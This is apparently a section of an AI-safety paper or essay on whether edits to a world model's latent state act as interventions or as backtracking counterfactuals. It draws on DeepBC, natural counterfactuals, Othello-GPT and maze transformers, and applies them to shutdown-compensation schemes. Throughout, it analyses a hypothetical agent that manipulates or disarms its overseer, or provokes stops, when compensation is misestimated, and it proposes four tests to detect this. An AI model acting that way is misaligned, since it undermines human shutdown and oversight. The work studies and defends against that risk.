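The designer can narrow this gap by having the overseer record what they want before each draw. The model can then learn from the drills in which the overseer wanted a shutdown as a separate group. These drills also provide the evidence that an indifference scheme needs after a real shutdown. In the runaway-project example, a model given only the fact that the draw let the project continue would value it at 7, the average for all projects. If the record also shows that the overseer wanted to stop the project, the model can infer that it was runaway and value it at 10.

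To learn this, the model needs drills in which the overseer wants a shutdown but the project continues because of the draw. That is dangerous when the overseer is right. A sensible designer would let the overseer cancel the drill in an emergency, but the remaining drills would then leave out the most dangerous projects, and the results might not apply to those projects.

People may also behave differently in a drill. If they know a stop was random, they may wait for the machine to restart, whereas if they had chosen the shutdown, they would investigate and perhaps cancel the project. If the overseer never cancelled anything during drills, the model would predict no cancellations, even if real shutdowns often led to them. Keeping the draw secret wouldn't solve this, because people would then probably react as they do to a fault. The agent might also treat drills differently, which is a form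 of Soares's objection that an agent can notice when a cause is artificial.

One of these differences could help. An overseer who has agreed to let a random draw overrule them has little reason to fight back when it does. A model trained on such drills would predict that the project continues without a fight and assign that outcome the full 10 units. The agent would then have no reason to disarm the overseer in advance, although the model would mispredict what people would do if the real button failed.

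## Image generators that compute both kinds of counterfactual

Some image generators use a causal graph written by their designers, so researchers can compute both kinds of counterfactual for the same image. Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations*, used handwritten digits in which stroke thickness influences brightness, and both influence the image. Each of these steps has its own learned network. An intervention can therefore cut the link from thickness to brightness, whereas none of the five edits to DreamerV3's latent state had a separate link to cut.

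### Finding the closest background

Their method, deep backtracking counterfactuals or DeepBC, computes the backtracking answer. It assumes that each network is invertible, so that once a variable's causes are fixed, each of its values corresponds to exactly one value of its background term. The calculation has three steps:

1. Run the networks backwards to turn the actual case into background values *u*.
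2. Among the background values *u*′ for which the unchanged networks produce the supposed event, find those that minimise Σ *k*ᵢ(*u*′ᵢ − *u*ᵢ)².
3. Run the networks forwards from *u*′.

Each weight *k*ᵢ, which is 1 by default, determines how strongly the method holds one background term in place. Together, the weights define the backtracking conditional.

In practice, the optimisation version replaces the strict requirement in step 2 with a penalty of 1,000 times the squared gap between the supposed value and the value the networks produce. In each round, it approximates the networks with linear functions near the current solution and solves the simpler problem exactly. About five rounds are usually enough. The sampling version starts from this solution and repeatedly takes a small step to lower the total, adding random noise each time. In the long run, it visits a background whose total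 is *L* with probability proportional to exp(−*L*), so it returns a range of alternatives instead of one.

The digits come from a dataset called Morpho-MNIST, which has known equations:

thickness = 0.5 + *n*_T

brightness = 64 + 191 × σ(2 × thickness + 0.5 × *n*_B − 5)

Here *n*_T and *n*_B are background terms, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Take a digit with a thickness of 2.5 and a brightness of 160, and suppose its brightness had been 232. An intervention leaves the thickness at 2.5. Backtracking has to raise the sum inside σ by 2. Raising *n*_T by one standard deviation adds about 1.26 to that sum, and raising *n*_B by one standard deviation adds 0.5. Measured in standard deviations, the smallest change that works raises the thickness to about 3.4, which accounts for 86% of the increase in the sum.

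When Kladny and colleagues supposed a brighter digit, backtracking also made it thicker, as in the training data, while intervening produced a bright digit with unusually thin strokes. When they supposed a different thickness, the two methods agreed, because thickness has no cause in the model for backtracking to revise. The same holds for a shutdown that depends only on a random draw.

The 86% share corresponds to *w* in the runaway-project example, where the agent manipulated the overseer if *w* was above 1/3. Raising the weight on thickness moved DeepBC's answer towards the interventional one. In the approximation above, the share falls to 1/3 at a weight of about 13, and to 1/48, the threshold when a runaway project is worth 100 units, at a weight of about 300.

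These results depend on the causal graph. When Kladny and colleagues trained the model with the arrow reversed, so that brightness caused thickness, the answer to a question that supposed a different thickness depended on the choice of distance, which can't happen with the correct graph. Nobody specifies the arrows in a world model like DreamerV3, so a designer couldn't rule out this error.

### Beards, and what the measures compare

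Backtracking doesn't always revise a cause. Kladny and colleagues also used photographs of celebrities, with a graph in which age and gender influence beards and baldness. To give an elderly woman a beard, DeepBC changed her gender, which also made the person in the new image balder. To remove a man's beard, it changed only the beard's own background term, much as an intervention would. Many men have no beard, so his age and gender didn't have to change. By the same reasoning, backtracking from a shutdown would tend to leave the overseer's decision alone if machines often stopped for other reasons.

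The researchers compared the methods on 500 random suppositions about these photographs. Lower numbers are better.

| Average measure | Intervention | DeepBC |
|---|---|---|
| Squared change in the visible attributes | 0.513 | 0.611 |
| Squared change in the background terms | 0.674 | 0.498 |
| Improbability of the resulting attributes | 0.374 | 0.301 |

DeepBC's lead on the second measure is expected, since it searches for small changes to the background. With absolute instead of squared distances, that lead almost disappears (0.314 against 0.310), and the standard deviations in the table's comparisons are all larger than the averages. Kladny and colleagues also point out that no true counterfactual exists to check the images against, so we can't tell from these results which method is more accurate. The results do show a trade-off in which the intervention kept more of the visible facts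 and backtracking produced more probable combinations.

### When an intervention leaves the training data

A generator may predict improbable combinations badly, so in 2024 Hao, Zhang and colleagues proposed a compromise in *Natural Counterfactuals With Necessary Backtracking*. In their example, a bus brakes suddenly, and Tom falls and injures Jerry. An intervention keeps Tom standing still while the bus brakes hard, but the data may contain no such case. A "natural" counterfactual also changes the braking, so that the bus slows down gradually.

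The method looks at the supposed variable and everything upstream of it. Each value must be plausible given its causes, which means that it can't lie in the most extreme fraction ε at either end of its distribution:

ε < *F*(value | its causes) < 1 − ε

*F* is the probability of a value that low or lower. Among the cases that meet this condition and include the supposed event, the method picks the one with the smallest total change in the observed variables. If the plain intervention already meets the condition, the method leaves the causes unchanged.

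Hao and colleagues tested this on four small simulated systems, on Morpho-MNIST and on two sets of computer-drawn teapots. In one simulated system, the average error in a downstream variable was 0.297 under intervention and 0.114 with the new method. For the digits, a separate network estimated the thickness and brightness of each generated image, and they compared the estimates with the values the generator was supposed to draw. The table covers about 10,000 suppositions about brightness, with ε at 0.001.

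| Supposed brightness | Cases | Thickness error: intervention | Thickness error: natural | Brightness error: intervention | Brightness error: natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible at the actual thickness | 5,865 | 0.159 | 0.160 | 3.97 | 4.01 |
| Plausible only at another thickness | 3,159 | 0.460 | 0.171 | 8.95 | 4.49 |
| No plausible solution found | 975 | 0.450 | 0.466 | 14.3 | 14.1 |

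The whole gain comes from the middle row. Hao and colleagues report overall thickness errors of 0.283 and 0.164, which make the gain look slightly larger than it is because the second average excludes the cases without a solution. Excluding those cases from both averages lowers the intervention's error to about 0.264.

The gain on the teapot images was larger when the teapot's properties had strong causal links between them. With weak links, the error in the teapot's depth barely changed, from 0.025 to 0.024. With strong links, it fell from 0.100 to 0.058. Strong links make more combinations of properties implausible, so more interventions fall outside the training support. The link between an overseer's decisions and the machine stopping is strong in this way when those decisions almost always determine whether it stops.

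These errors measure how faithfully the generator draws the case it receives, and the two methods give it different cases. A low error for "the bus slowed gradually and Tom stood" doesn't help someone who needs to know what would have happened if Tom had stood while the bus braked hard. Hao and colleagues accept this and consider interventional counterfactuals better for learning the effects of actions, provided the model infers them correctly, but they argue that using unreliable ones is dubious.

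### A generator can backtrack by itself

One of their images suggests that a designer can't avoid backtracking just by asking for an intervention. The original digit had a thickness of 4.7 and a brightness of 252, and the counterfactual brightness was 82. Under the true equations, a digit that thick would need an *n*_B about 13 standard deviations below average to be so dim. For the intervention, the generator was supposed to keep the thickness at 4.7, but the digit it drew measured 2.6.

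The natural counterfactual revised the thickness to 1.4, close to typical for that brightness, and the generator drew 1.8. So the intervention had drifted about 64% of the way from the actual thickness to the revised one. If a world model drifted as far when it imagined an unstopped runaway project, *w* would be 0.64. Honesty would then be worth about 5.1 and manipulation 6, even though the designer had asked for a do-intervention.

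The revision of thickness to 1.4 was also larger than necessary. Under the true equations, a thickness of about 2.1 would have met the condition at ε = 0.001. The learned networks only approximate those equations, so a search for "as little backtracking as possible" may produce more backtracking than the designer intended.

### Holding chosen causes fixed

Later methods give the designer more control over which of the causes change. Fatemi, Sharifian and Yassaee (2025), in *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations*, minimise the change in the observed variables plus λ times the change in the background. In their loan example, a model classifies a 24-year-old woman who wants to borrow $4,308 over 48 months as high-risk, and they ask what would have made her low-risk.

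| Method | Age | Loan | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 24 | $4,308 | 32.8 |
| Mixed, λ = 1 | 24 | $4,087 | 33.0 |
| Mixed, λ = 1.2 | 24 | $3,736 | 33.3 |
| DeepBC | 27.2 | $2,727 | 35.7 |

DeepBC, which ignores how far observed variables move from their actual values, changed the borrower's age and the size of the loan as well as its length. Adding a term that counts these visible changes kept her age fixed and the loan closer to its actual size. A similar term could discourage an edit from changing a project that the model had already seen was runaway.

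Fatemi and colleagues also prove that, with invertible mechanisms, the interventional answer is one of the possible backtracking answers. The supposed variable's own background term can account for the whole change, as when the overseer's finger slips, but only if the term can take the necessary value. In three simulated models, Liu and colleagues found that the unchanged mechanisms could have produced 100%, 88% and 0% of the interventional outcomes. A model in which the overseer never slips would resemble the third, because its unchanged mechanisms could not produce the interventional outcome.

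A designer can require this answer by using the method in *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (De Aguas and Jullum, 2026), which lets the designer list the background terms that may change and fixes all the others at their actual values. The paper's worked example has the same equations as the earlier model with X, Y and Z, and the counterfactual is again that Y had been 3. If only Y's own term may change, the answer is the same as under a do-intervention. If only X's term may change, the difference in Y comes entirely from upstream. If only Z's term may change, there is no answer, because Z has no influence on Y.

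In the runaway-project example, the designer would fix the project and let the overseer's mood vary. That gives a *w* of 0 without a weight of 300. Nobody fights back, because the imagined overseer is content.

A variable can still change when its background term is fixed. De Aguas and Jullum tested a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. They let only the background term for education change and supposed that the prediction was favourable. Working hours still rose with an average probability of 0.77, because education influences them in the model. Likewise, an overseer whose background term is fixed will still react differently if the project changes.

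### A realistic shutdown usually has a decision behind it

Someone who edits a latent state has a good reason to keep the result realistic, since a world model predicts poorly from states unlike any it has seen. But a penalty on unrealistic states also pushes the edit towards backtracking. In the 1,000 episodes used earlier, 475 shutdowns followed a decision by the overseer and 25 didn't. Suppose the overseer has made no decision, and the designer chooses the shutdown edit with the lowest value of

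size of the edit − β × ln(frequency of the resulting combination)

where β is the strength of the penalty. A shutdown without a decision has a penalty of 3.69β, and a shutdown with one has a penalty of 0.74β. The edit will therefore invent a decision whenever doing so adds less than 2.94β to its size. If only one shutdown in 1,000 happened without a decision, that figure would rise to 6.9β. The more reliably shutdowns follow the overseer's decisions, the harder the penalty pushes the edit to include one.

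The condition of Hao and colleagues works more like a threshold. For a yes-or-no event, the simplest equivalent requires the event's probability, given its causes, to exceed ε. The overseer lets a runaway project continue about one time in 1,000. With ε at 0.0001, "no stop" is plausible enough, so the project stays runaway, the lost future is worth 10 and honesty scores 7. With ε at 0.01, "no stop" is too improbable for a runaway project, so the method has to make the project modest. The lost future is then worth 4 and honesty scores 4, so the agent manipulates the overseer, which scores 6. On the digits, 0.01 gave the lowest errors of the three thresholds the researchers tried.

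So better prediction can make the incentive worse. A model that predicts a modest project perfectly undervalues the stopped runaway project by 6 units. An interventional estimate could be almost 2 units too low and the agent would still be honest. An estimate that is too high is also dangerous, because the agent then gains from every stop and may try to provoke one. But a designer can look for both errors by letting some projects finish and checking what they were worth. More accurate predictions about modest projects, by contrast, won't correct the value assigned to a runaway one.

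Backtracking is a reasonable tradeoff for realism when the agent's reward doesn't depend on the answer, for example when an engineer asks what would have led the overseer to let a project run. It may also be acceptable inside an indifference scheme if the agent can't influence the revised cause and the revision doesn't change the project's value, as with a worn switch. If the edit revises the project, the designer needs to know that *w* stays below the manipulation threshold, including in situations the agent might seek out.

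A designer can also use the plausibility condition only as a warning. When an intervention fails the condition, the designer would withhold the estimate and collect more data instead of letting the method revise the causes. Shutdown drills would supply the missing cases. If, on one day in ten, a coin toss decided whether the project stopped, runaway projects would continue about 5% of the time instead of 0.1%. "No stop" would then meet the condition even at ε = 0.01, and the natural counterfactual would leave the project runaway, as an intervention does.

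## Editing the board inside a game-playing transformer

Othello-GPT is a small transformer that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Unlike the image generators, it has no causal graph, and its designers gave it neither a board nor the rules. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) found a representation of the board in the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a prediction. When they changed one square in that representation, the network predicted moves that were legal on the changed board. This is the best-known evidence that a latent edit can work as an intervention.

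### Changing one square

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves records where each player put a disc but not its current colour, and the current colours determine which moves are legal.

Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer network on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its first choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation can't explain this, because a network trained on games using only three of the four possible opening moves still chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time. A small nonlinear readout recovered the state of the squares with an error of 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 26% on a network with random weights.

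To edit a square, the researchers adjusted the activations in small steps until the readout gave the new colour, then let the network continue. If the new board had *N* legal moves, they compared these with the network's *N* most probable moves and counted both the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it left out. Half of the 2,000 test boards were unreachable by legal play.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that a simpler edit was enough to flip a disc or remove it, namely adding one vector to the activations at each layer. Linear readouts had done badly at telling black discs from white, but they reached 99.6% accuracy at telling whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

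| Edit | Errors per board without the edit | Errors per board with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Small steps, reachable boards | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Small steps, unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| One vector, disc flipped | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| One vector, disc removed | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The basic finding has held up in later work. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found that seven language models learned the board layout in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. *MetaOthello* (2026) repeats the edit on variants of the game, and a readout fitted to ordinary Othello could edit boards under a changed rule about as well as one fitted to that variant. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) uses the same kind of edit to check a more structured readout.

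### The edited present and the recorded past

Suppose a researcher flips the disc on one square. Under an intervention, the players made the same moves as before and only the disc is different, whereas under backtracking they must have made different moves. Legal moves in Othello depend only on the current board and whose turn it is, so both readings predict the same legal next moves, and the researcher can't use the error counts for reachable boards to distinguish them.

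The unreachable boards are more informative. No legal game leads to them, so backtracking gives no answer, while an intervention still determines which moves are legal. The low error on these boards shows that the network can predict legal moves from an edited board even when the board has no possible history.

The error counts don't show whether the edit also changed the network's record of how the board arose. Nanda and colleagues found part of such a record, a linear representation of which discs the latest move had flipped. When they removed the "flipped" signal for one disc, the errors measured against the board with that disc flipped back fell from 1.69 to 0.49. The network therefore uses its record of the latest flips to predict the next move.

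Chess would allow a sharper test, because a player may castle only if the king has never moved. Suppose the king has moved, and a researcher edits it back onto its starting square. Castling is still illegal under an intervention, because the king's earlier moves still happened, but it may be legal under backtracking, because the king may never have moved.

It isn't clear how much of the past such networks keep. In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar edited a chess-playing transformer and report that its activations respect the Markov property of chess, which means that only the current position matters, however it was reached. But Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, describe earlier work by Vafa and co-authors on an Othello model trained on championship games. That model would predict a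 move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board.

Cao and colleagues also put illegal moves into the game record. Othello-GPT's activations jumped more at an illegal move than at a legal one about 68% of the time, where chance is 50%. They left open whether such traces affect the model's behavior. An edit that imposes an improbable shutdown might leave a similar trace, and the model might then predict what follows an anomaly.

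### Later layers can restore the old board

A transformer keeps a separate vector for each position in the sequence. Each layer updates these vectors, and a position can draw on earlier positions but not later ones. Li and colleagues edited only the last position, so their edit couldn't change what the network had stored at earlier moves. A do-intervention on a shutdown should likewise leave earlier records unchanged. However, the game-playing network's later layers can draw again on what it stored at earlier moves, which still describes the actual game.

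In one example from Li and colleagues, they flipped a disc at the fifth layer, but the readout at the next layer gave the old colour again. The new colour persisted only after they repeated the edit at further layers. They got the best results by editing five layers in a row. Nanda and colleagues also had to edit several layers. They suggest that the network may still use information from earlier layers, or that it may repair its own computation.

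Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, favour the first kind of explanation, that facts about the real game leak from the unedited positions into later layers. They suggest that someone could devise a single-layer edit that covers every position.

Language models also show evidence of repair, but in experiments that delete components rather than replace one fact with another. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that after researchers removed an attention head, a part that moves information between positions, neurons in the final layer changed their output and made up for some of the loss. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a search for the backup heads that take over. Removing the right three heads identified the backups with a score of about 0.94, where 0.5 is chance, while removing other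 sets that did similar damage scored 0.40. The response therefore depends on which circuit is missing, not just on how much damage the removal does.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) interprets the backups as counterweights that are present all along and become visible when a component is removed. If that is right, editing one component would leave its counterweight pushing towards the old prediction.

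Both Othello teams scored only the next move, but an imagined future has to run for many steps. At each new step, the transformer starts again from the recorded moves, which the edit did not change. Its early layers would therefore compute the old board, and only its later layers could use the edited vector. If the same thing happened after an edit that removed a shutdown, the machine might stop again partway through the rollout.

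This would matter even if the edit left the overseer's decision and the project unchanged. In the runaway-project example, suppose a share ρ of rollouts immediately revert to a stopped project worth 0. The compensation then falls from 10 to 10(1 − ρ), and honesty is worth 7 − 5ρ. The agent manipulates the overseer when ρ exceeds 0.2.

One remedy is to edit every layer, but this may change too much, according to *MetaOthello*. Another is to edit the earlier positions as well. Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) did this in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, using networks that read a maze as a list of connections and then write out a path. They switched the feature for one connection on or off at every semicolon in the list, and the network often chose a path that fitted the changed maze. In one network, adding connections worked in 35% of cases, although the same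 network failed when given mazes with that many connections as text.

For a shutdown, however, the earlier positions contain the overseer's reasons. Removing everything that could bring the shutdown back would mean removing the alarm, the warning messages and the decision itself. The more of these a designer removes, the closer the edit comes to backtracking.

Spies and colleagues also found it easier to add a connection than to remove one, partly because one of their two networks already failed on the longer lists used in the removal tests. This difference could be a problem for a compensation term, which requires removing a shutdown that happened. In Othello, however, removing a disc produced the fewest errors.

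### Readouts the model may not use, and edits that work for the wrong reason

For *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess models and played against them, choosing legal moves that would make the board readout as wrong as possible. For the models with the largest training sets, only 2% to 19% of the illegal replies were legal on the board given by the readout. The rest were illegal on that board too. They conclude that the board readouts have little causal connection with the moves in most of these models.

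This is a good reason not to rely on readouts alone, but it may not apply to edits in the middle of a network. Their readouts used the last layer, where little computation remains, while the Othello edits began earlier. Davis and colleagues succeeded with 88% of their chess edits when they used linear readouts, measured by the probability of legal moves, but with only 41% when they used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into separate features. Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)*, found that edits should get weaker as the game gets longer, or the moves stop making sense.

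Othello-GPT doesn't rely only on its representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues found that, late in the game, the correct legal moves often appear at an earlier layer than the complete board. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg allow for this by calling a world model causal if it determines some aspect of the output, and causally complete only if it determines all of it. In a model of an overseer, a similar shortcut could bypass the edited representation.

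An edit can also produce the expected result through a mechanism that the network never normally uses. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) constructs a tiny network that assigns an input to class A if its score is positive. Natural A inputs score 0.25 and 0.5, and B inputs score 0. Adding the difference between the two classes' average activations, as one would add a shutdown direction, gives the B inputs scores of 0.5 and 0.25, so the edit appears to have turned both into A. But the score of 0.5 comes entirely from a unit that no natural input activates. In a larger version, the same edited input is classified as A in some contexts and as a third class in others, including contexts where it would not be assigned to that third class without the edit.

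Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by training edits to stay close to natural activations that have the intended combination of values. For a shutdown that nobody chose, a designer could take these activations from shutdown drills.

### Four tests for a shutdown edit

These experiments concern board games and mazes, but they suggest how to test a shutdown edit. Suppose, as before, that the overseer cancels the project after 80% of the shutdowns they chose and 10% of other shutdowns. The overseer also writes in a diary on 90% of the days when they decide on a shutdown, whether or not the machine stops, and on 5% of other days. In the first three tests, the machine is running, the overseer has made no decision, and the edit adds a shutdown. The fourth test uses the runaway-project example, and its edit removes a stop.

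| Test | Result of a do-intervention | Result of backtracking |
|---|---|---|
| Read out the overseer's decision before and after the edit | Stays near 0 | Rises towards 1 |
| Ask the model how likely a diary entry is | 5% | Up to 90% |
| Compare cancellations in rollouts with drills where the overseer had made no decision | 10%, as in the drills | Up to 80%, as after chosen shutdowns |
| Find the most utility a planner will give up to stop the overseer from intervening | 0 | Up to 3 units, if the edit makes the project modest |

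The designer should take the decision readout at the edited position and at every later layer and position. Readings from earlier positions can't change, so they would make any edit look like a do-intervention.

The readout may also be detecting the shutdown instead of the decision. In the earlier set of 1,000 episodes, the two agreed 950 times, so a readout that detected only shutdowns would be 95% accurate. Such a readout would report a decision even after a perfect do-intervention. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) addresses a similar problem in Othello by measuring how well one could predict the board from the placement of discs while ignoring flips. Only accuracy above that level is evidence that the network tracks flips. For the overseer, the designer can check the readout on the 50 episodes where the decision and the shutdown differ.

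A complicated readout may also compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the model, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns about the original nonlinear readouts of the board. Even a good readout may find a copy of the decision that the model doesn't use.

The diary test avoids the problem of unused copies because it measures the model's own prediction. It works because the decision affects the diary by a route that doesn't pass through the shutdown. But the prediction would also stay at 5% if the model had never learned that connection, or if later layers had undone the shutdown. The designer should first check that a real decision raises the prediction to about 90%, and then that the model still represents the machine as stopped when it predicts the diary entry.

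The opposite error is also possible. If the overseer would write about an unexplained shutdown, the prediction will rise even under a do-intervention, and drills would show by how much. The designer should also repeat the test in different situations, since an edit can work well in one context and badly in another.

The designer has to check the drills where the overseer wanted a shutdown separately from those where they didn't, because an edit that replaced the actual decision with a coin toss would also match the 45% cancellation rate across all drills.

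Small leaks are hard to detect this way. If the edit introduced a spurious decision in 2% of rollouts, the cancellation rate would rise from 10% to only 11.4%. That difference would reach twice the standard error only after about 1,800 drills without a decision. Even a perfect match can mislead if people behave differently in drills.

**The planner.** The designer uses the edited model to set the compensation, then gives a planner the option of persuading the overseer and varies *m*, the utility that persuasion uses up. Manipulation is worth 7 − *m* and honesty is worth 7 − 3*w*, where *w* is the weight on a modest project, so the planner manipulates when *m* is below 3*w*. If it stops manipulating when *m* reaches 0.6, *w* is 0.2. This is the most direct of the four tests because it measures the motive itself.

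The test doesn't always identify the kind of counterfactual, though. Even under a perfect do-intervention, Taylor's resistance problem may lead a planner to disarm the overseer, giving up as much as 2 units to do so if a fight would do 4 units of damage. Conversely, backtracking to a lenient mood would look like a do-intervention. The designer can separate these cases by running the test with an overseer who can't fight back and reading out the overseer's mood.

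Two errors can also cancel. With a *w* of 0.2, the edit assigns a stopped runaway project a value of 8.8 units instead of 10. If the edit also overvalued every imagined future by 1.2 units, the planner would have no reason to prevent stops. But it would receive 5.2 units for a modest project worth 4, and so have a reason to get modest projects stopped. The designer should therefore offer the planner ways to provoke stops as well as ways to prevent them.

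A planner may also miss a useful form of persuasion that a better one would find. Balogh and Jelasity's chess models show how much ordinary testing can miss. Those trained on 10 million random games made legal moves more than 99.7% of the time in such testing, but an opponent that looked for moves likely to produce an illegal reply got one in at least 97% of games. A weak planner's honesty is therefore little evidence that a stronger one would be honest, and the designer would have to repeat the test whenever the planner improved.
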